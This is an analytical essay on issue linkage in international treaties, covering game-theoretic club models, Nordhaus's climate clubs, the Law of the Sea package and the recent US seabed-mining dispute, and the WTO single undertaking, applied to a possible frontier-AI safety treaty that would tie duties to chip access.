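Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject conditional on agreement on another. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most of the well-known attempts came from states trying to use their strength on one subject to get their way on others. They proposed that linkage can also benefit both sides, as trade does. Suppose a treaty on incident reporting would leave State A 6 better off and State B 2 worse off, while a treaty on chips would leave B 6 better off and A 2 worse off. Each state would reject one of the two treaties, but a single treaty covering both subjects would leave each of them 4 better off.

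Adding subjects does not always help. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) uses a variety of international cases to examine what happens when negotiators add or remove issues and parties. An added issue can create or widen the range of deals that everyone would accept, but it can also narrow or eliminate that range. If A and B added a third subject that made A worse off by 5 and B better off by only 1, A would end up 1 worse off than with no treaty and would reject the whole package.

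Economists later treated the linked subjects as games that the same countries play at the same time. In *Interconnected games and international environmental problems*, Folmer, Mouche and Ragland (1993) argued that connecting the games could lead countries to cooperate without cash payments. For instance, a country that gains from cleaner rivers could make trade concessions to its upstream neighbour instead of paying it.

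This exchange makes a treaty worth signing, but it doesn't necessarily stop a state from leaving while the rest stay. *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) distinguishes profitable agreements from stable ones. An agreement is profitable if each member does better than it would with no agreement. It is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the ten-state game, universal adoption is profitable because each state gets 5 instead of the 0 it would get with no agreement, but it is unstable because a state that leaves gets 9.

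Negotiators can make cooperation on a public good more stable by tying it to a club benefit, which they can deny to outsiders. Carraro and Marchiori recount that Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco proposed linking environmental protection to joint research and development in the 1990s, so that a country that did nothing for the environment would lose its share of the research and development. Barrett suggested linking environmental protection to trade, and other economists suggested linking climate talks to debt relief swaps. A package treaty is what *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) calls a "tie-in", a requirement that agreements span several subjects, so that countries cannot choose different partners for each.

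### The ten-state game with a club benefit

Now suppose the ten states also share a club benefit, such as access to advanced chips. The table shows one state's payoff when the other nine have adopted the safety duty. The "leak" is the fraction of the club benefit that a state can get without adopting the duty.

| Situation | Payoff if it adopts | Payoff if it stays out | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
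| No club benefit | 5 | 9 | Stays out |
| Benefit of 4, no leak | 9 | 9 | Has no reason to leave |
| Benefit of 6, no leak | 11 | 9 | Adopts |
| Benefit of 6, one third leaks | 11 | 11 | Has no reason to leave |
| Benefit of 6, half leaks | 11 | 12 | Stays out |
| Benefit of 6, available without the duty | 11 | 15 | Stays out |
| Leading state with a cost of 15, benefit of 6 | 1 | 9 | Stays out |
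| Leading state with a cost of 15, benefit of 14 | 9 | 9 | Has no reason to leave |

The package holds when *b*(1 − *l*) is at least *c* − 1, where *b* is the club benefit, *l* is the share of it that leaks to outsiders and *c* is the cost of the duty. The temptation to free-ride, *c* − 1, is 4 for an ordinary state, so a benefit of 4 is enough if none of it leaks. A benefit of 6 is enough as long as no more than a third leaks.

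If states can have the benefit without the duty, all ten take the benefit and none adopts the duty. Each ends up with 6 instead of the 11 it would have had under the package. Separate agreements on chips and safety would produce this result even if every government preferred that all ten adopt the duty.

A leading state has more to lose from delay. If the duty costs it 15, it needs a benefit of 14, or 21 if a third of the benefit leaks. With these numbers its adoption would be a net loss, because it costs 15 and yields only 10 across all ten states. The bargain makes sense only if restraint by the country with the most capable models protects everyone more than restraint by the others does, which seems likely. If its adoption is worth 3 to every state, the total gain is 30 and the benefit it needs falls to 12, which is still three times what an ordinary state needs.

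### What the benefit has to be like

The benefit must remain valuable after many states have joined. In Carraro and Marchiori's model of joint research, a member's gain at first rises with membership, because its firms get better technology and take market share from firms outside. As membership grows further, there are fewer outside firms to take customers from, so the gain shrinks. The benefit of access to frontier chips may shrink in the same way, because a government that wants them in order to stay ahead of a rival gains less once the rival has joined too.

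Members must also be able to deny the benefit to outsiders. Carraro and Marchiori treat this as a matter of degree, which for research depends on whether inventors can patent their results and on how long and how broadly the patents apply. With AI, smuggled chips or models with public weights would let outsiders get more of the benefit.

Members must also be willing to deny the benefit when they lose something by doing so. Suppose a chip supplier earns 2 from sales to a state that has refused the duty. If it stops selling, it loses 2 for as long as the buyer refuses. If the buyer accepts the duty, the supplier regains its sales, and every member gains 1 from the additional adoption, including those that had no sales to lose. Each supplier would therefore rather have another supplier stop selling, and a single supplier that keeps selling can make the others' refusal ineffective. Members could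 require all suppliers to stop at the same time or compensate them for lost sales.

The table assumes that nine states are already in, so it doesn't show how the club gets started. Suppose the benefit comes from the members themselves, and each gives every other member two thirds of a unit. With all ten inside, each still receives 6. But a state that joins three others receives only 2, less than the 4 it saves by staying out. A state gains by joining only when at least seven others are members; with six, it makes no difference. There are then two stable outcomes, one with everyone in and one with everyone out, and a cautious government may wait indefinitely for others to join first.

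A treaty can solve this problem by entering into force only after eight states have ratified it. No state is then bound by the duty before enough others have joined to make membership worthwhile, and once eight have joined, the other two gain by joining too. This rule also gives no single country a veto, unlike the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which requires ratification by every state on a list. For AI, however, eight ratifications may not be enough if none of those states makes chips.

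### Nordhaus's climate clubs

Nordhaus tested the same idea with economic data. In his proposed club, members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, one for each combination of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. Each region joined if membership increased its economic welfare. A computer program then changed the membership of randomly chosen groups until it found no group that would gain by switching.

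At a tariff of zero, no region joined at any carbon price. With tariffs, the results depended on how much the club demanded:

| Minimum carbon price per ton of CO2 | Result |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | All regions join at tariffs of about 2 to 3 per cent |
| $50 | The club achieves over 90 per cent of the possible gains at a tariff of 5 per cent or more |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even at 10 per cent |

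Nordhaus calculates whether the United States would gain by joining a club that all other high-income countries have joined, assuming a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff it would gain $44.1 billion, because it would escape the other members' tariffs and collect its own.

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 for the same reason that the leading state in the ten-state game stays out. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, but the loss from the tariff doesn't, so a tariff that is large enough to enforce a modest obligation can be too small to enforce a demanding one. Participation also varied widely by region. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 per cent, the United States in 70, China in 63 and South Africa, whose economy is carbon-intensive, in 45.

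Nordhaus's results come from simulations of a club that has never existed, and he offers them as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal. He also assumes that members profit from penalising outsiders, since trade models suggest that a country gains from charging a small tariff. Denying chips to outsiders would be much harder, because a supplier that turns away a customer loses the sale.

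He also assumes that states first amend trade law to forbid non-members from retaliating. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, consider this assumption critical and doubt that a promise not to retaliate would be credible, since countries refrain from imposing tariffs only because they expect others to retaliate. In their model, if retaliation is possible, linkage can no longer make joining the best choice regardless of what others do. At best there are two stable outcomes, as in the version of the ten-state game where members supply the benefit, and at worst the prisoner's dilemma remains. China's threat of countermeasures against the US chip rules of November suggests that an AI club should expect retaliation too.

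Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a laboratory experiment comparing two voting rules for linkage. Under the first, a single player's vote was enough to make the whole group play the linked game. Under the second, linkage took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. Groups attempted linkage more often under the first rule but coordinated successfully more often under the second. The second rule also led to higher payoffs overall, especially when the gains from trade were small compared with those from the public good. Laboratory players don't face pressure from parliaments or chip companies, as governments do, but the result supports agreeing on a threshold for linkage before anyone starts to exclude outsiders.

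### Evidence from military alliances

Linkage is hard to study in real treaties because archives preserve agreements far better than failed talks. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) therefore collected data on European alliance negotiations that failed between 1860 and 1945 and combined them with a database of alliances that states concluded. He compared negotiations in which someone offered trade concessions with similar ones in which nobody did. Trade offers substantially increased the chance of an agreement, by 36 percentage points according to his doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*.

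Poast's dissertation also examined whether linked treaties last by looking at buffer states, which lie between two rivals that recently fought a war. These states are so exposed to invasion that allies hesitate to stand by them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies committed fewer opportunistic violations.

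The estimate of 36 points rests on few cases. Of 308 European alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945, 127 failed, and only 12 included an offer of trade. Allowing for offers that historians may have missed lowers the largest possible effect to 23 points. Comparing similar negotiations also cannot rule out that governments offered trade mainly when they already expected to agree. In a very small sample from before 1860, when European governments valued trade agreements less, offers of trade were associated with a 51-point lower chance of agreement. This figure deserves little weight, because the theory would predict that an unwanted benefit has no effect rather than a harmful one, but it is a reason not to assume that every added benefit makes agreement more likely.

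The alliance evidence also concerns a different problem from AI safety. The negotiations involved at most five states, and other states could see when an ally broke its promise in wartime, whereas a government can hide an AI incident.

### What linkage can cost

Each added subject gives every state another possible reason to refuse. Suppose ten states must all agree, and each has a 95 per cent chance of accepting any given subject. All ten would accept a single subject about 60 per cent of the time, but would accept every subject in a package of three unrelated ones only about 21 per cent of the time. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because states may accept a subject they dislike in return for one they want. But it applies when negotiators add subjects without finding such trades, which are harder to find in complicated packages.

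A coalition that cooperates on too many issues may also attract only a few countries, according to work by Alberto Alesina and colleagues that Carraro and Marchiori cite. Linkage can also reduce cooperation on an issue where it was already working. If ten states already trade chips under a separate agreement and then make that trade conditional on admitting evaluators, a state that refuses evaluators leaves the chip agreement as well. If that state makes the chips, the others lose the benefit that was supposed to keep states in the package. In Carraro and Marchiori's model, countries must therefore agree unanimously to link before they negotiate the terms. Each votes for linkage only if its worst outcome under a linked agreement is better than its best outcome under separate ones.

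Negotiators can ask for less to keep every state in. Suppose the club benefit in the ten-state game is only 2, too little to sustain the full duty. A weaker duty that costs 2 and gives every state 0.5 creates a temptation of 1.5, which is less than the club benefit, so all ten would accept it. Apart from the club benefit, each would net 3 instead of the 5 it would get if all ten met the full duty. Barrett's work on consensus treaties concerns this choice between a shallow treaty with nearly universal membership and a deep one with few members. The shallow treaty can achieve more. In one of Nordhaus's results, with middling tariffs, a target price of $100 produced a lower average global carbon price than a target of $50, because most regions chose to pay the tariff when the target was $100.

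A package also creates a surplus that its members can fight over. Nordhaus describes three regions that share a surplus of 300 and decide by majority. If each starts with 100, two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a similar deal can overturn any other division. He therefore excludes payments between members and prefers one carbon price for all. By the same reasoning, a package treaty that gave each country its own chip quota would invite constant renegotiation. A single licensing rule for every member that performs its duties would be more stable.

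The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom drew a different lesson from the conflict between breadth and depth, arguing for starting with the few states that most want strong obligations and admitting others as they become willing to accept them. The founders can then agree on deeper terms than a conference of all states would, and later entrants have to accept those terms.

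For frontier AI, the success of starting small depends on who the founders are. Without the United States or China, the states that signed the Call for Control could agree on strict duties, but they could withhold little from outsiders except access to their own markets. Starting small is therefore most promising if the first members include at least one country that others depend on for chips or models, though such countries have the least reason to go first.

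## How did the law of the sea package hold, and where did it come apart?

The drafters of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea tried to settle almost every use of the ocean in one treaty and to make each government accept all of it. They included every government from the start, rather than beginning with a few willing states. This largely worked in terms of membership. The Convention had 172 parties as of April 2026, including the European Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026). But the United States has never joined, and in late 2026 its government was considering whether to let a company mine the international seabed under American law alone.

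### Who wanted what

In 1958, an earlier UN conference adopted four separate conventions instead of a single package. They covered the territorial sea, the high seas, fishing and the continental shelf, and an optional protocol covered disputes. Governments could choose which to join, so one that wanted the oil and gas off its coast could join the continental shelf convention without joining the one on conserving fish.

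None of the four fixed the width of the territorial sea, the belt of water where a coastal state has sovereignty. The traditional width was 3 nautical miles, but by the 1960s many states claimed 12. This alarmed the naval powers, because a strait less than 24 miles wide, such as Gibraltar, which narrows to about 8, could then lie entirely inside territorial waters. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" there, but submarines must travel on the surface and aircraft have no right to fly over. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both wanted their submarines and aircraft to keep passing freely through such straits.

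Many coastal states cared more about fish and oil. Latin American governments had claimed resources out to 200 miles since the 1940s, and African governments took up the idea in the 1970s. Island nations such as Indonesia wanted control over the waters between their islands, and landlocked states wanted access to the sea.

The third large subject was the deep seabed. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction be the common heritage of mankind. Parts of it are covered with potato-sized nodules containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Developing countries wanted an international authority that would control mining, share the revenue and run mines of its own. Industrial countries, whose companies had the technology, wanted secure rights to mine.

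The outline of a trade emerged early. Naval powers would accept 12-mile territorial seas and 200-mile economic zones. In return, coastal states would accept "transit passage", the right of ships and aircraft to cross straits without stopping, and of submarines to do so submerged. Developing countries would get an international seabed regime. The exchange was always rough, because nobody could calculate how much seabed revenue a right of passage was worth.

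### How consensus joined the parts

The conference that wrote the Convention met from 1973 to 1982. Under a "gentleman's agreement", delegates would not vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. The developing countries, which held a majority, therefore could not simply vote through a seabed regime, and the naval powers could not settle the rules for passage through straits among themselves.

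The conference divided the subjects among three committees. In 1975 each committee's chairman wrote a single text as a basis for negotiation, and in 1977 the conference combined these into one composite text. From 1978, nobody could revise it unless the change came out of the negotiations or had wide enough support in the full conference to improve the prospects of consensus. A delegation that disliked a clause had to find a version that others preferred, usually by giving way on something else. Every clause stayed provisional until the end, so a government that was happy with the text on straits could not treat it as settled and stop negotiating about the seabed.

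Because no part of the text was final until all of it was, one important government could unsettle years of work by changing its mind. In March 1981, when the text was nearly finished, the new Reagan administration suspended US participation to review the whole draft. It returned in 1982 with a long list of amendments to the seabed part, which most developing countries regarded as an attempt to renegotiate a deal they had already made concessions to get.

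### The locks in the text

Article 309 forbids all reservations and exceptions unless another article expressly permits them. Without it, a state beside a strait could have refused overflight while keeping its 200-mile zone. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's president, explained at its close that the text allowed no reservations because the compromises formed an integral whole.

Article 310 lets states make declarations, for example to bring their laws into line with the Convention, as long as the declarations do not exclude or modify the legal effect of its provisions. States have tested that limit. When it signed in 1982, the Philippines declared that its signature did not impair its sovereign rights under its constitution. Australia, the Soviet Union and others objected that this amounted to a reservation, and the Philippines later replied that it would harmonise its legislation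 with the Convention. China made a more durable declaration when it ratified in 1996, reaffirming what it considered a coastal state's right to demand prior approval or notice before foreign warships pass through its territorial sea. The Convention mentions no such right and several naval powers deny that it exists, but no court has settled the question.

Article 311 limits side agreements in much the same way as the general law of treaties. It is stricter about the seabed, where the parties may not amend the basic principle of common heritage or join any agreement that departs from it. A member that signed a rival mining pact with the United States would therefore risk breaching the Convention, even though the United States is not a party. A state can withdraw on a year's notice, but only from the whole Convention.

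### The exceptions

The Convention obliges its parties to accept binding settlement of many disputes, by a court or by arbitration. This was itself part of the package, since states that had conceded rights wanted someone to decide what the concessions meant. Some governments would not accept judges on their most sensitive questions, however, so the negotiators built in exclusions. Some are automatic, such as disputes about a coastal state's management of the fish in its own zone. Others are optional, and under Article 298 a state can declare at any time that it will not accept binding procedures for disputes about:

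- the boundaries between neighbouring states' waters, and historic bays or titles, although some of these disputes must still go to conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report
- military activities, and certain law enforcement activities in the economic zone
- matters that the UN Security Council is dealing with

China excluded all of these in 2006. When the Philippines began arbitration against it in 2013 over the South China Sea, China argued that the case was really about boundaries and sovereignty. In 2016 the tribunal accepted jurisdiction over most of the claims and decided most of them for the Philippines. But it found that a standoff between the two countries' ships at Second Thomas Shoal was a military matter that it could not judge. China refused to take part in the case and rejects the award.

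An exclusion under Article 298 exempts a state from compulsory dispute settlement, but not from the underlying duty. The package stays legally whole because China still owes the same duties as every other party. In practice, though, a state can more easily reinterpret a duty that no court can examine. Governments would probably demand the same exception in an AI treaty, because they would not want foreign judges to examine military uses of frontier models. An exception for any model with a military use could cover almost all frontier models.

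The optional exceptions in Article 298 do not cover the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the special court for deep-seabed disputes, so the negotiators applied their strictest system of adjudication to the subject that divided them most.

### The refusal of 1982

Part XI of the Convention created the International Seabed Authority to control deep seabed mining. A company applying for a contract had to propose two sites of equal value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company. The Reagan administration objected to several provisions, including compulsory technology sales, production limits, and a review procedure that could change the rules for the United States without the Senate's consent. It had no comparable complaint about straits or economic zones.

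The conference voted on 30 April 1982 at the request of the United States, with 130 in favour, 4 against and 17 abstentions. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained, while France and Japan voted in favour. In July, President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. According to the Congressional Research Service, some other industrial countries also refused to sign or said they could not ratify without important changes to Part XI.

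Israel, Turkey and Venezuela were the other three states to vote against the Convention. Turkey and Venezuela disputed maritime boundaries with their neighbours. Turkey wanted to make reservations and had proposed deleting Article 309, which bans them, but the conference rejected the proposal by a large majority. Neither country has joined since, so the ban on reservations also kept out states that did not object to the seabed regime.

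The industrial states had an alternative to the treaty's rules on seabed mining. The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, and West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union soon had similar ones. In 1984 eight industrial countries, including the United States and Japan, agreed not to license overlapping sites.

Meanwhile, the Convention needed 60 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. It reached that number in November 1993, almost entirely through developing countries, and was due to take effect a year later. Few members of its new Authority would then have been able to pay for it, and fewer would have had companies able to mine. Because the threshold counted only the number of ratifications, the treaty could enter into force without the states on which its seabed part depended.

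### The 1994 rewrite

UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar started informal talks about Part XI in 1990. By then the Cold War was ending, metal prices were low and commercial mining looked decades away. The talks led to the Implementation Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. The agreement met most American objections.

| Subject | Part XI as of 1982 | Under the 1994 Agreement |
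|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise if the open market does not supply it | No compulsory sale |
| The Enterprise | Runs its own mines with loans and guarantees from member states | Begins with joint ventures, and members need not finance its mines |
| Production | A ceiling protects countries that mine the same metals on land | No ceiling |
| Decisions | The majority can outvote the industrial states on many questions | Groups such as major consumers and investors can block decisions in the Authority's Council, where the largest economy has a seat if it joins |
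| Later changes | A review conference can adopt amendments that bind every party | The review procedure no longer applies |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of a contract | No fixed fee until production begins |

The Agreement was titled an agreement on "implementation", but it prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict. The drafters took care not to let states choose between the two texts. A state that ratifies the Convention after July 1994 also accepts the Agreement, no state can accept the Agreement without the Convention, and the two apply as a single treaty. Under a simplified procedure, silence could count as consent for states that had already ratified the Convention. Some of those states never formally accepted the Agreement but take part in the Authority, which operates under it.

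On one reading, this saved the package. Germany, Italy, France, Japan, China, Russia and Britain all joined between 1994 and 1997. No state obtained the right to accept the rest of the Convention without Part XI, or reopened the articles on straits or economic zones. Common heritage survived as a principle, and sites were still set aside for developing countries. Those countries also gave up little of value at the time, since an Enterprise without money or technology would not have mined anything.

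The opposing reading is based on what each side gave up. Developing countries had accepted transit passage and the other navigation rights partly in return for the seabed regime. In 1994 they lost much of that regime and received no navigation concessions in return. The states that had refused to join in 1982 received better terms than those that had ratified promptly. If governments expect this to happen again, it is sensible for them to hold out for better terms.

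The second reading describes the bargain better, although the first is right about the law. Anyone who joined still had to accept the whole package, but its terms changed after most states had accepted them. The United States had pressed hardest for the changes, yet it still has not joined. President Clinton sent the Convention and the Agreement to the Senate together in October 1994. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them.

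### The United States goes its own way

For three decades the United States stayed outside the treaty but followed the Authority's work as an observer, and nobody mined the deep seabed commercially. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts since 2001, but it cannot issue mining contracts until its members agree on rules. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Authority missed that deadline and another in 2025.

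Nauru was sponsoring a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. In March 2025 the company complained that the Authority had no mining code and was unwilling to deal with its contractors, and sought permission to mine under US law instead. On 24 April President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which directed the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up licences and permits for seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction. The legal basis is the 1980 mining law. According to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), the US government treats such mining as a freedom of the high seas. Customary law determines whether a state outside the Convention still has that freedom.

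NOAA issued a new rule under the 1980 law on 21 January 2026. According to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the rule lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit at the same time, and formally asserts NOAA's authority to grant both. The next day, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific, up from about 25,000 in its 2025 application. Part of this area is also covered by exploration contracts that the company's subsidiaries hold with the Authority.

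NOAA then processed the application more slowly than the company had hoped. In August NOAA announced in its notice *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) that the application contained all the required information. It invited comments for 60 days and received more than 1,600. On 3 November NOAA wrote to the company that it expected to decide on certification by mid-December instead of the end of October, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026).

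Certification would mean NOAA considers the company financially and technically capable and its plan consistent with the law, but it would not allow any mining. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) says the December decision is on the licence and permit themselves, but the company's update lists an environmental review and a separate final decision after certification. The company wants the permit before it commissions its equipment in the last quarter of 2027. In the spring it had expected the whole process to end by March 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

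*Deep-sea mining auction in California sparks concern for Pacific Islanders* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that NOAA was still reviewing applications for international waters in late November. The auction in that article is a separate matter because it offered leases near American Samoa, in waters under US jurisdiction, where the Convention would also leave the minerals to the coastal state.

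At least three other firms have applied for exploration licences in the same zone. In October Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) compared the areas sought under American law with those the Authority has licensed.

### How the Authority and other states responded

Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, responded to the executive order within a week, stating that no state may mine the international seabed outside the Convention's framework, whether or not it has ratified the Convention. China's foreign ministry called the American move a violation of international law.

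The Authority has no power over the US government, but it has contracts with The Metals Company's subsidiaries. Its Council asked its Legal and Technical Commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations. The subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga responded by suing the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. These were the Chamber's first contentious cases, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

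On 18 July 2026 the Chamber issued provisional orders, which protect the parties' rights until a final judgment. It told the Authority to follow due process and give both subsidiaries enough information to answer the inquiry, and to respect the same standards in deciding whether to extend the Nauru-sponsored contract. This summary comes from the winning side, in The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026). The orders do not decide who is right, as EJIL: Talk! points out. By 30 July the Authority had extended the contract, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026).

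The company therefore still holds exploration rights from the Authority while it seeks an American permit for some of the same seabed. The Authority may yet find a breach, but a contractor is entitled to a fair procedure first, which takes time. A treaty body trying to cut off an AI company's access to chips would face the same delay.

Other members have not agreed on what to do. The Authority's assembly ended its annual session on about 1 August without agreeing on mining rules. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reports that more than 45 states now want a moratorium, by the environmental group WWF's count. WWF complained that the assembly's only significant decision besides the budget was to give mining companies provisional observer status. Greenpeace wanted members to act together against countries and companies that mine on their own.

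So far, the most immediate legal obstacle to the American route may be American law. On 30 September, two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying a second application by the company, this one for exploration only. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), they argue that NOAA had to let the public see the relevant documents before certifying it.

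### Why exclusion was so weak

The Convention's members had little they could withhold from the United States. The US navy continued to use the straits, and in 1983 the United States proclaimed its own 200-mile economic zone, while other states largely acquiesced. A ship can collect nodules from the ocean floor whether or not its government has ratified the Convention. The one exclusive benefit members can offer is a mining contract that the other 171 parties recognise, but the Authority has not yet been able to issue one. If NOAA grants a permit before the Authority finishes its rules, American companies can mine under US law while members' companies wait, and staying outside the Convention will be more attractive than joining.

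Parties to the Convention might have more power on land. Article 137 bars them from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the Convention's rules, and The Legal 500 warns that companies mining under American authority face legal risks through other countries' domestic laws. The Metals Company may send its first nodules to an existing plant in Japan, which is a party. Japan could conceivably refuse them, but it would lose business and strain its relations with the United States, its main ally, and it is unclear whether Article 137 requires a refusal.

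Chips are easier to withhold than seabed nodules, but only for the governments that license their export. The United States is one of them, so it would be in a stronger position outside an AI package than it was outside the law of the sea convention. If it stayed out, the members could either try to exclude American companies from their markets or rewrite the safety duties until it was willing to join.

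Negotiators took the second course in 1994. The Agreement needed several industrial states to enter into force, but not the United States in particular, so the concessions took effect whether or not the Senate approved them. To guard against this, AI negotiators who weakened evaluation access to win over one government could make the weaker terms apply only once that government had ratified. The original duties would remain until then, so the government would gain nothing by holding out.

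## What have trade, ozone, nuclear and pandemic treaties shown about tying duties to benefits?

The members of the law of the sea convention had little to withhold from a state that refused to join, and in 1994 they rewrote its seabed rules to win over the industrial countries. That same year, trade ministers signed a package whose sponsors controlled the world's two largest markets, and a government that refused it stood to lose access to both. Treaties on ozone, nuclear weapons and pandemics have also exchanged duties for benefits, but they have differed in how they treat outsiders.

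### Trade: from optional codes to a single package

From 1948 the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed most trade between market economies. Under its most-favoured-nation rule, each party had to give every other party the lowest tariff it gave anyone. A developing country could therefore keep its own tariffs high and still benefit when the United States and Europe cut theirs for each other. Steinberg (2009) writes in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* that most developing countries in GATT did this, and that the large economies tolerated it for decades because they had little interest in small markets.

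The Tokyo Round of trade talks, held from 1973 to 1979, went beyond tariffs to produce codes on subsidies, anti-dumping duties, product standards, government procurement and other subjects, and each government chose which ones to join. *Single Undertaking* (Patel, 2003), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, explains that some states, mainly developed ones, joined every code while many others joined none. The large traders had negotiated the codes among themselves and then presented them to everyone else. The codes also did little about the farm subsidies and textile barriers that mattered most to poorer exporters.

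Critics in the United States called the countries that stayed out free-riders. Patel doubts that these countries gained much, because negotiators had long chosen products for tariff cuts so that most of the benefit went to countries offering something in return. He cites a calculation that, in two rounds before Tokyo, the countries offering something supplied as much as 90 per cent of American imports of the products concerned. If that is right, only about a tenth of the benefit went to countries that offered nothing.

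In 1986 ministers in Punta del Este, Uruguay, opened a new round of trade talks and declared that its launch, conduct and results would be "parts of a single undertaking". At first this phrase concerned how governments would negotiate. The European Community had proposed it largely to protect its farm policy, because it could then hold up the whole round if it disliked the terms on agriculture. Some Latin American farm exporters supported it because nobody could then finish the round without dealing with agriculture. They used this leverage in Brussels in 1990, when they rejected a compromise among the industrial countries. In 1987 India read the phrase as carrying no presumption that every result would bind every party.

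That changed in December 1991, when GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, issued a draft of the entire agreement. It required governments to accept every subject, including services and intellectual property. Negotiators could change the text only by consensus, so the changes made over the next two years were those the major traders wanted.

### How the large markets closed the alternative

Developing countries could still have stayed in the old GATT, kept the tariff treatment it guaranteed them and ignored the new agreement. The United States and the European Community could not simply abolish the old GATT. It let individual parties withdraw but had no procedure for ending the agreement itself, as the trade bulletin SUNS (1990) reported during the negotiations.

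Steinberg describes their solution, which they initially called "the power play". In 1991 they agreed to leave GATT 1947 and sign GATT 1994, which had the same substance but a separate legal existence. Their promise of most-favoured-nation treatment would then extend only to countries that accepted the whole package. Article II of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* implements this design by making the agreements on goods, services, intellectual property and disputes binding on all members, and by declaring GATT 1994 legally distinct from GATT 1947.

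Suppose access under the old GATT is worth 10 to a developing country, and the package adds 2 in new access but costs 5 in patent fees and administration. While the old agreement lasts, the country gets 10 by refusing and 7 by accepting, so it refuses. Once the large markets have left the old agreement, refusing is worth close to nothing, so the country accepts 7. It signs voluntarily but ends up worse off than before the talks began. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002) concludes that GATT rounds opened under consensus rules but closed through bargaining power, with lopsided results that did not necessarily benefit everyone.

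The two powers may not have agreed on timing. In November 1994 a US official announced that the country would give 60 days' notice of withdrawal from the old GATT as soon as Congress approved the new agreement, according to *US to Give Notice to Quit GATT 1947* (Raghavan, 1994). All the other delegations preparing the World Trade Organization (WTO) wanted the two agreements to overlap for a while so that slower governments would have time to ratify. The parties settled on a one-year overlap, and the old GATT ended at the end of 1995. Almost all of its 128 members had joined the WTO by the end of 1996.

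The package had some gaps. The WTO's *Plurilaterals* lists four agreements that remained optional, on civil aircraft, government procurement, dairy products and beef. Members ended the dairy and beef agreements in 1997. The least developed countries had to make only those commitments that suited their needs and administrative capacity, but they could not leave out a subject entirely. An AI treaty could likewise give states without a frontier developer simpler reporting duties instead of an exemption.

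The WTO has no inspectors. Governments notify one another of their trade measures, and a company that loses sales to an illegal barrier has a strong incentive to complain to its own government, which can bring a case. If the losing state does not comply, the winner can raise its own barriers, sometimes in a different field. In 2000, for example, the WTO authorised Ecuador to suspend European intellectual property rights in a dispute about bananas.

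This procedure ties the subjects together even after a state has joined, but it needs a working court. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, and a losing state could then stall a ruling by filing an appeal that nobody could hear. Violations of an AI treaty might also go unnoticed abroad, because a skipped evaluation does not reduce a foreign company's sales.

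### Why the same method stalled the Doha Round

WTO members began another broad round of trade talks in Doha in 2001, with a deadline of January 2005. They again negotiated it as a single undertaking, a rule the WTO's staff summarised as "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The members never finished the round, and in 2015 they could not agree to reaffirm its mandate.

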